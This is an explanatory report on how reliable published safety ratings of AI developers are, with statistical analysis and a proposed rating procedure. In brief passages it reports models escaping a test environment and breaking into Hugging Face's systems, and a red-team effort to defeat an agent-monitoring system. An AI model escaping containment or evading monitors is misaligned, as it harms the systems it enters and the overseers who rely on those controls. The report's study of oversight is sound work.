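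This finding probably applies to the AI Safety Index, because each of its reviewers also decides what matters most. The figure of 0.27 is harder to apply, because it counts differences in strictness as error, and these largely cancel out when the same people grade every company. The replies also came from four capable models and mostly got good marks, so there may have been few large differences between them. Some AI developers publish detailed test results while others publish almost none, so ratings of them should be more reliable.

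Individual experts in other fields are about as unreliable as the psychiatrists. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians rated answers to questions about diabetes, with a reliability of 0.27 for one rater and 0.53 for the average of three. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) found reliabilities between 0.18 and 0.29 for single reviewers of grant applications at four Norwegian funders. They estimated that reaching 0.75 would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application. In *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) combined 48 studies and found an average reliability of 0.34.

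A reliability of 0.3 is therefore a realistic guess for one expert judging quality. It may be too low for the AI Safety Index, and 0.5 is a reasonable alternative that allows for the larger differences between AI developers.

### The margin of error in the Summer 2026 Index

The institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the margin of error from the data. They can estimate it by assuming a reliability for one reviewer and using the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the reliability of an average of several:

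reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of reviewers and r is the reliability of a single reviewer. If r is 0.3, seven reviewers together have a reliability of 2.1/2.8, or 0.75. If r is 0.5, they have a reliability of 3.5/4, or 0.875. The formula assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, so it overestimates reliability if they share a bias.

The next step is to work out how far apart two companies' scores must be before chance disagreement becomes an unlikely explanation:

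margin = 1.96 × √2 × standard deviation × √(1 − reliability of the average)

The 1.96 gives 95 per cent confidence, and the √2 accounts for error in both scores. The nine companies' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.85, so the margin is about 1.2 points if a single reviewer's reliability is 0.3, and about 0.8 points if it is 0.5. On the grade-point scale, 1.2 points is more than a full letter grade.

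| Company | Clearly ahead of, if r = 0.3 | Clearly ahead of, if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2.66) | Meta and all five companies below it | Meta and all five companies below it |
| OpenAI (2.28) | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | Meta and all five companies below it |
| Google DeepMind (2.01) | xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral |
| Meta (1.32) | None | DeepSeek, Mistral |
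| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral (0.88 to 0.33) | None | None |

Of the 36 possible pairs of companies, 14 are clearly different at the lower reliability and 19 at the higher one. Under either assumption, the Index can't separate any two of the top three companies, any two of the bottom five, or Google DeepMind in third place from Meta in fourth. Some of the remaining differences may also be due to chance. If all nine companies were equally good, testing all 36 pairs at 95 per cent confidence would still produce nearly two false differences on average.

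Both reliabilities are assumptions, and the calculation wrongly treats all seven reviewers as having graded everything. If only three graded each domain and r is 0.3, the margin grows to nearly 1.6 points and only nine pairs still differ by more than that. But the overall score averages six domains, so if 0.3 is the reliability of one reviewer's grade in a single domain, some of the errors will cancel out and the margin will shrink.

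The error also probably differs between companies. Grades can't go below 0, so reviewers have little room to disagree about a company whose average is an F. If four reviewers graded a domain and the average was below 0.7, none of them could have given a B. The true margin is probably smaller than the calculated one near the bottom of the table and larger near the top.

These calculations do not allow for faults in the evidence. All seven reviewers read the same grading sheets, so anything the institute's staff missed affects all their grades. When Naik and colleagues tested ratings of AI agents, changing the files caused far more disagreement than having a new panel judge the same files. The real uncertainty could therefore be well above the calculated margin.

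### Scores from one edition to the next

Earlier editions provide a rough check on these estimates. The table adds scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* and its December 2025 *AI Safety Index Report*.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
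| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

The December and July 2026 scores have a correlation of 0.96, well above a reliability of 0.75 or 0.875, but most of the reviewers were the same both times. A reviewer who overrates a company in December will probably do so again in July, so the correlation is better evidence that the panel is consistent over time than that a different panel would give similar scores.

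Nearly all of the correlation also comes from the gap between the top three and the rest. Among the other five companies, the rank correlation between the two editions was only 0.1. In December these five were within 0.19 points of one another, much less than either margin, so the change in their order isn't surprising. Some of that change may be real, since Meta published a more detailed framework and xAI stopped answering the survey.

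DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and fell back to 0.47 within a year. Its practices may have improved and then deteriorated, but both changes in score are smaller than the 0.8-point margin, so either could easily be noise.

### SaferAI and the Index on the same companies

Five companies have both a SaferAI score and a framework that the institute's reviewers graded. Here are SaferAI's overall percentages and the Index's grades for the Safety Frameworks domain:

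| Company | SaferAI | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33 | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21 | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16 | D+ | D |

The rank correlation between SaferAI's scores and the July 2026 grades is 0.9, because the two orders differ only in which of Meta and Google DeepMind comes third. The agreement is close, but it is based on only five companies. Of the 120 possible orders of five companies, five would match SaferAI's at least this well, so a random order would do so about 4 per cent of the time.

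The two ratings also aren't independent, because they share indicators and evidence. Their dates differ too, and the Anthropic framework that got a B- in July 2026 isn't the one SaferAI scored. The December 2025 grades are closer in time to the frameworks SaferAI scored, but the rank correlation using those grades is only 0.58. The highest possible correlation was 0.87, because three companies tied on C+ and two on D+ in December.

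Stelling and colleagues rank Meta above Google DeepMind, but other raters don't. AI Lab Watch, for example, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues explain that SaferAI scores only what a framework commits a company to, whereas the other raters also consider safety research and reports on individual models. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

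This is a good explanation of the difference from AI Lab Watch and from the Index's overall scores, but not of the Safety Frameworks grades. For those grades, the institute's reviewers were also supposed to judge frameworks, and they still put Google DeepMind ahead in both editions. They may have given more weight to security, for which they praised Google DeepMind, or a company's general reputation may have influenced their grades. The frameworks had also changed by July.

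The gap between the two companies may not need much explanation, since it is only one percentage point in SaferAI's results. If risk treatment counted for 40 per cent and the other three dimensions for 20 per cent each, Google DeepMind would lead by about 22 to 21. Nobody knows which weights are right, so it would be better to treat the two as tied.

### Pressures to inflate

Publishing the criteria for a grade helps companies improve, but it also lets them see what to write to score well. On its page for the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute lists how each company can improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of the advice requires real change, such as having OpenAI assess risks before it uses a model widely inside the company. A developer could follow other advice, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, mainly by writing a document. Max Tegmark,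 who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey is already affecting discussions inside companies. That may be good for safety, but it also means companies are paying attention to what earns a grade.

The transparency index shows how much this kind of effort can raise scores. In 2024, companies could submit their own reports for the first time, and the average score rose from 37 to 58 out of 100 on the same indicators. In 2025, scores rose by about 10 points after companies replied to the first scoring, and Wan and colleagues conclude that effort considerably affects results. The final 2025 average was still only about 41, no doubt partly because the index used different indicators and included new companies. Because the index measures disclosure, a rise after companies publish more is a real improvement. But a safety rating based on documents could rise in the same way without any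 change in how a company tests its models.

Raters can also be close to the companies they rate. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, and G42 leads Meta by three percentage points in SaferAI's ratings, a gap that a slightly generous reading of a few criteria would be enough to produce. Conflicts like this will be hard to avoid in such a small field. One of the researchers behind the 2025 transparency index took a job at Google that October. The team disclosed this and said the scores were final before he started, but a prospective employer could still influence a rater.

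Companies can also look more compliant by promising less. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models become too dangerous. In some cases, the promise to pause now depends on what competitors do. A rating of whether companies keep their promises would reward this, because vague promises are hard to break.

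A rating of the framework itself may not fall when the company weakens a promise, though it should. The Index's grade for Anthropic's framework rose from C+ in December to B- in July, although in February the company had replaced its promise to pause with a weaker one. Reviewers criticised this retreat but praised the framework's detail and its provisions for outside review. They may have been right that the framework was better on balance, but a buyer who saw only the grade would not know that the company had weakened one of its most important promises.

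New laws are likely to produce more frameworks, but not necessarily firmer commitments. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. The fine is small for companies of this size, but it still gives their lawyers a reason to prefer "we may" to "we will". SaferAI's ratings encourage firmer wording by giving "we may" a lower score. An Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, requires independent audits, which could do more to prevent inflated ratings because auditors may see records that the public can't.

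A publicly traded developer has another reason to want a good grade, because investors may use it to judge the risk of lawsuits or new regulation. It also has a reason to be careful about what it says, because shareholders can sue over misleading statements. These two incentives may lead it to publish polished documents that commit it to very little, although this is a guess.

So far, the Index shows no sign of general score inflation. The seven companies rated in all three editions since July 2025 averaged 1.40, then 1.64, then 1.47, and Anthropic's score has hardly changed. However, reviewers may have become stricter as models became more capable, and the July 2026 edition added two indicators. Either change could hide a rise in scores that came from better paperwork.

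### Whether broad tiers hold

These ratings may be able to sort companies into broad groups even if they can't rank them one by one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the top three places in every edition of the Index, including the first in 2024, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. Each of them is clearly ahead of xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral whether a single reviewer's reliability is 0.3 or 0.5. Different reviewers would probably reach the same result on these nine comparisons.

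The boundary below the top three is less certain. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's press release for the December edition, Cumming (2025) described a "clear and growing divide" between the top three and the rest. The gap between third and fourth place had widened from 0.53 points in July 2025 to 0.91 in that edition, but by July 2026 it had narrowed to 0.69. Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are best treated as a middle group whose boundaries are uncertain.

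The groups also depend on what raters measure. Wan and colleagues put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the middle tier for transparency, with DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, none of which the Index covers, were in the top tier. xAI and Mistral were in the bottom tier, as they are in the Index, so the evidence that these two disclose little is fairly strong. Disclosure may also partly explain the Index's tiers, since only the top five companies answered the institute's survey in 2026.

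Even a correct tier is a poor guide to which developer is most dangerous. The institute's report describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest models as capable enough for the US government to restrict their release, while DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute chose its companies. A developer with a C+ and a very capable model could pose more risk than one with an F and a weaker model. A regulator deciding whom to inspect first should therefore look at what each company's models can do before the grades.

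## How to test and report a rating of AI developers

Anyone who rates AI developers can test how reliable the rating is before publishing it. This requires at least two raters who work separately, and a plan that the organisers make before the raters start. The procedure here adapts El Emam and Goldenson's guidelines for agreement studies to a field with about a dozen companies and few settled standards.

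### Fixing the use and choosing the access

The organisers should first write down what the rating is for, because the use determines how much evidence and how many raters they need. A campaign group that wants to embarrass the weakest companies only has to sort companies into broad bands. A buyer choosing between two shortlisted suppliers has to tell them apart, and a regulator needs findings that would survive an appeal.

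The next choice is how much the raters will see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. The costs are very rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors would still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Testing a model from outside with its safety filters on or off; written statements; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
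| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of training logs; internal safety documents and records of decisions; staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, including their weights; any process, decision or relevant employee | Very sophisticated deception | Several million a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million a year |

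Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be practical by the middle of the year and the top two levels still needed research. The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings are based on less access than even AAL-1 requires.

These levels grade how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the developer is. An AAL-3 audit could find that a company's security is very poor, and a very careful company may have had only an AAL-1 audit. Buyers who are used to maturity levels could easily mistake "audited at AAL-3" for a high safety rating.

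*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) combines access and practice in one rating from 1 to 4. A 1 means the assessors had inadequate access, and a 4 means they had adequate access and found best practice. The lowest rating for any stage of a system's life becomes the overall rating. This gives companies a strong reason to open their records. But a company that withholds records on one stage gets the same 1 as a company that refuses all access, and both rank below one whose records show bad practice. Publishing access and practice as two separate results would be clearer.

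### What auditors have tried since January 2026

Auditors have had more access this year than before. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also gave METR non-public information about how they use and monitor AI agents.

METR then tried working inside a company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of its system for monitoring its own agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI after its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts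 AI models. The investigators couldn't query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Both visits were as short as an AAL-1 audit but gave the evaluators a closer view of one part of the company than AAL-1 requires. A longer audit doesn't always get more access, so auditors should report both duration and access, not just a level. Because METR sent only one person to Anthropic, nobody knows whether a second evaluator would have found the same weaknesses.

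Google DeepMind tried a different kind of access in August. Evaluators tested a Gemini model in an encrypted environment, where they couldn't see its weights and Google couldn't see their questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Hiding the questions stops a company from preparing its model for the test. The evaluators were AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute (OpenMined, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*). AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score (MINT Research, 2026, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*). The method can make a test result more trustworthy, but it can't show whether a company's staff follow its safety procedures.

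More audits are likely. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. In December, six companies agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the year (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors need access to people more than to documents. But he also warned that auditors who share an office with a company's staff make friends with them and find it harder to criticise the company. One remedy would be to have a rater who never visited the company score the same evidence, so that the organisers can see whether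 visiting raters are regularly more generous.

### Writing anchors and training raters

Each anchor should come with an example of the evidence that would earn the rating. For testing new models for dangerous abilities, the anchors might look like this:

| Rating | Anchor | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Not achieved | Staff tested none of the last three models before release | Release records with no tests; staff confirm this |
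| Partially achieved | They tested some of the models, or finished after release | Test reports dated later than the release |
| Largely achieved | They ran the full set of tests on all three before release | Dated reports for every test and model |
| Fully achieved | They did so, and outsiders repeated some tests with similar results | The outsiders' own report |

Raters should record "cannot tell" when evidence is missing, instead of assuming that the developer ran no tests. A publisher that wants to penalise secrecy can do it openly with a separate rating for transparency.

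Raters also need to record the evidence for each score and how they searched for it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) ties each score for a country's AI policy to the provision that supports it, and records where the raters searched, what was missing and the cut-off date. With a similar record for AI developers, a second rater could check whether a low score came from bad practice or from a short search.

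The raters should then practise on a developer outside the sample, or on a safety framework that a company has since replaced. If they practised on a company they were about to rate, their discussion would settle some ratings in advance and make agreement look better than it was. Practice exposes unclear anchors and shows which raters are strict, but it may not remove the differences between raters, as the psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies found.

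### Rating separately and keeping the scores

At least two raters should score every item for every developer without discussing it with each other. Giving governance to one rater and security to another takes less work, but then no item has two ratings to compare. Under El Emam and Goldenson's guidelines, if the shared evidence isn't enough, the organisers collect more and show it to all the raters before anyone rates. Raters also don't alter the documents, which is sensible because highlighting would show the next rater what the last one thought important.

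A good general impression of a company can raise all of its ratings, which psychologists call the halo effect. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) probably contains an example. A panel at a global bank watched demonstrations of ten platforms for building AI agents and scored each platform on nine qualities. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the scores for different qualities move together, was 0.98, and eight of the nine qualities had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the total. Qualities as different as memory and support for technical standards shouldn't rise and fall together so closely, so the panel may mostly have been scoring the demonstrations. Ali and colleagues recommend asking for separate evidence on each quality and scoring the qualities in separate sessions. Raters of AI developers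 already know the companies' reputations, so they could score every company on one item before moving on to the next.

The bank's panel also didn't keep its members' individual scores, so Ali and colleagues couldn't calculate how closely the members agreed. The ranking matched the consensus the panel reached in discussion, but Ali and colleagues concede that the same people produced both. Saving the scores that raters give before any discussion takes almost no effort, and nobody can reliably reconstruct them afterwards.

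### Measuring agreement

Weighted kappa is a suitable measure of agreement when two raters both score everything on an ordered scale. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) recommends Krippendorff's alpha (a different measure from Cronbach's alpha) for larger panels or when some ratings are missing. Both kappa and Krippendorff's alpha compare the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha would suit the AI Safety Index because not every reviewer grades every domain.

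Many researchers skip this step. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, and 26 of them reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. The papers were chosen partly to illustrate known problems, so the share in the whole field may be lower.

Even a well-chosen measure of agreement is imprecise when the sample is small. For the seven mechanisms in *Beyond Training*, kappa was 0.74 with quadratic weights but only 0.53 without weights, so the same seven pairs of ratings could count as substantial or moderate agreement, depending on the weighting. The raters' instructions fixed the weights in advance, and the paper reports both figures, which is good practice. But neither figure is precise. By the usual approximation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the unweighted kappa runs from about 0 (chance agreement) to about 1 (perfect agreement).

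If raters agree about as well as a typical pair of raters in the SPICE trials, organisers need about 170 pairs of ratings to estimate kappa to within 0.1. Rating ten developers on 20 items would give 200 pairs, which is enough for the rating as a whole. Each item would have only ten pairs, so organisers should read the disagreements on an item instead of relying on its kappa.

Items that raters often disagree on need clearer anchors or better evidence. If one rater always scores an item lower, the anchor probably leaves the standard open to interpretation. If the disagreements go both ways, the evidence may be ambiguous. New raters should test the revised items, because the original raters will remember what they discussed. Deleting the difficult items would raise agreement, but those items may cover the most serious risks, just as the psychiatrists' difficult items covered suicide and self-harm.

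The raters should wait until then to discuss their remaining differences and settle on final ratings. They could explain their reasons at a workshop and then update their ratings, as in the Delphi study that Alaga and colleagues proposed. Collecting the updated ratings anonymously would give senior raters less influence. The publisher should report how much the raters agreed before this discussion, because the discussion is meant to produce agreement.

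This procedure tests only how people rate shared evidence. For two or three developers, a second team should also collect its own evidence, because the choice of evidence can affect ratings more than the choice of raters does.

### Whether to add raters or items

Kappa doesn't show where disagreement comes from. Generalisability theory divides the variation in ratings by source, which helps organisers decide whether to pay for more raters or write more items. Suppose that three raters score ten developers on 20 items, from 0 (not achieved) to 3 (fully achieved). Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, might divide the variation in these 600 ratings as follows (the numbers are invented):

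| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.30 | Some developers are better overall |
| Raters | 0.04 | Some raters are stricter with everyone |
| Items | 0.15 | Some practices are rarer than others |
| Developer × rater | 0.06 | Raters favour different developers |
| Developer × item | 0.30 | Developers have different strengths |
| Rater × item | 0.03 | Raters are strict about different items |
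| Remainder | 0.24 | Everything else, including slips |

When every rater scores every developer on the same items, strict raters and difficult items affect all developers equally and don't change the ranking. The error in comparing developers comes from the other three sources:

error = (developer × rater) / number of raters + (developer × item) / number of items + remainder / (raters × items)

reliability = developers / (developers + error)

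With two raters and 20 items, the error is 0.06/2 + 0.30/20 + 0.24/40, or 0.051, and the reliability is 0.30/0.351, or 0.85. The same formula gives the reliability of other designs:

| | 5 items | 10 items | 20 items | 40 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 raters | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 4 raters | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

When two raters score five items, doubling the number of items reduces the error more than doubling the number of raters. When they score 20 items, doubling the number of raters reduces it more. To decide which to add, the organisers can compare the first two terms of the error and add raters if the rater term is larger, or items if the item term is larger.

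They should also use the same raters for every developer. If a different pair rated each one, differences in the raters' strictness would no longer cancel out, and the reliability with two raters and 20 items would fall from 0.85 to 0.81.

The calculation treats the 20 items as a sample from many that would have worked equally well. If they are instead all the practices the publisher cares about, developers' different strengths are a finding rather than measurement error, and adding items helps little. Like any average of ratings, the calculation also assumes that the steps between rating levels are equal.

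Ten developers are too few to show precisely how much developers differ. In this example, the true variance between them could plausibly be from 0.12 to 1.1. That would put the reliability between 0.70 and 0.96, so the organisers should treat the estimate of 0.85 as a rough guide.

### Reporting the result

El Emam and Goldenson point out that a rating is only one of many an organisation could have received, so a buyer who ignores the error may unfairly penalise a bidder. In the example, an error variance of 0.051 gives each developer's average a 95 per cent range of about 0.4 either way. The publisher should therefore report an average of 2.0 as 1.6 to 2.4, and treat two developers as tied if their averages are less than about 0.6 apart. Ties can overlap, because A may tie with B, and B with C, while A is clearly ahead of C. Listing the pairs that clearly differ avoids this problem.

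The publisher should report a score and a range for each area before giving any total. These ranges will be wider than the total's because each area has fewer items. With five items, the range would be about 0.7 either way. If the publisher also sorts companies into tiers, it should check that they stay in the same tiers under other reasonable weights. At the bank, the gap between the top two tiers was 18.7 points, while the five platforms in the top tier were within 7.5 points of one another. Two other sets of weights changed the order within tiers but moved no platform to a different tier.

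The report should give the date of the latest evidence and list what would make the rating out of date. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a major change to a model. A date alone wouldn't be enough for companies that release several models a year.

Readers also need to know who paid for the rating, which raters have advised or worked for the companies, and what the companies held back. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers be allowed to remove only narrowly defined sensitive information, and that evaluators say whether the removals affect their conclusions. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle, told Krywko that such decisions would be political and commercial, not technical. Publishing the number of removals and refused requests would at least let readers compare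 companies.

When indicators change between editions, the publisher should recalculate the old scores using only the indicators that both editions share. When raters change, the new raters could score a few of the previous edition's files, which would show whether a company's score moved because the company changed or because the raters did.

### Judging someone else's rating

A reader can check a published rating with a few questions:

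- What decision is it meant to inform?
- Did the raters see internal records and talk to staff, or only read what the company published?
- Are the anchors clear enough for a stranger to apply?
- Did at least two people score every item separately, and can readers see those scores?
- How far did they agree before discussion, and on how many ratings?
- Does each area have its own result, with a range, and does the publisher treat close companies as tied?
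- Has the company released a major model or changed its policy since the evidence was collected?
- Who paid, who has ties to the companies, and what changed since the last edition?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) does well on some of these questions, such as whether each area gets its own result, but badly on those about ranges, agreement and individual scores. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains, so its first place depends little on how the institute weights them. However, its lead over OpenAI is within the estimated margin of error.

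How reliable a rating has to be depends on the harm that a wrong one could do. Caban proposes a minimum Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for decisions about deployment or legal compliance. The older convention cited by El Emam and Goldenson requires 0.9 for important decisions. One way to compare these thresholds is to imagine two equally good panels rating the same developers, with a pass mark in the middle of the field. If the scores follow a bell curve, the panels would disagree about who passes this often:

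| Use | Suggested reliability | Developers that pass with only one panel | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | 0.7 | 1 in 4 | Published documents, if the publisher reports only broad groups |
| Purchasing | 0.8 | 1 in 5 | AAL-1 or higher, with a profile of the areas the buyer depends on |
| Legal consequences | 0.9 | 1 in 7 | AAL-2 or higher, with a separate finding on each requirement |

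Caban's 0.80 seems too low for legal consequences. Even at 0.9, a penalty based only on an overall grade would often depend on which panel did the rating. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 avoids this problem because its annual audits check compliance with the law's own requirements. A company can dispute a finding that it broke a particular requirement more easily than an overall grade of C.

The auditors will need checking too. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California will bar anyone not on a state register from auditing AI, and a companion law provides for officials to develop standards for auditors. Virginia is studying a licensing scheme. Before registering auditors, a state could require applicants to rate the same practice files. This would show how closely they agree before any company's legal position depends on their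 judgement.
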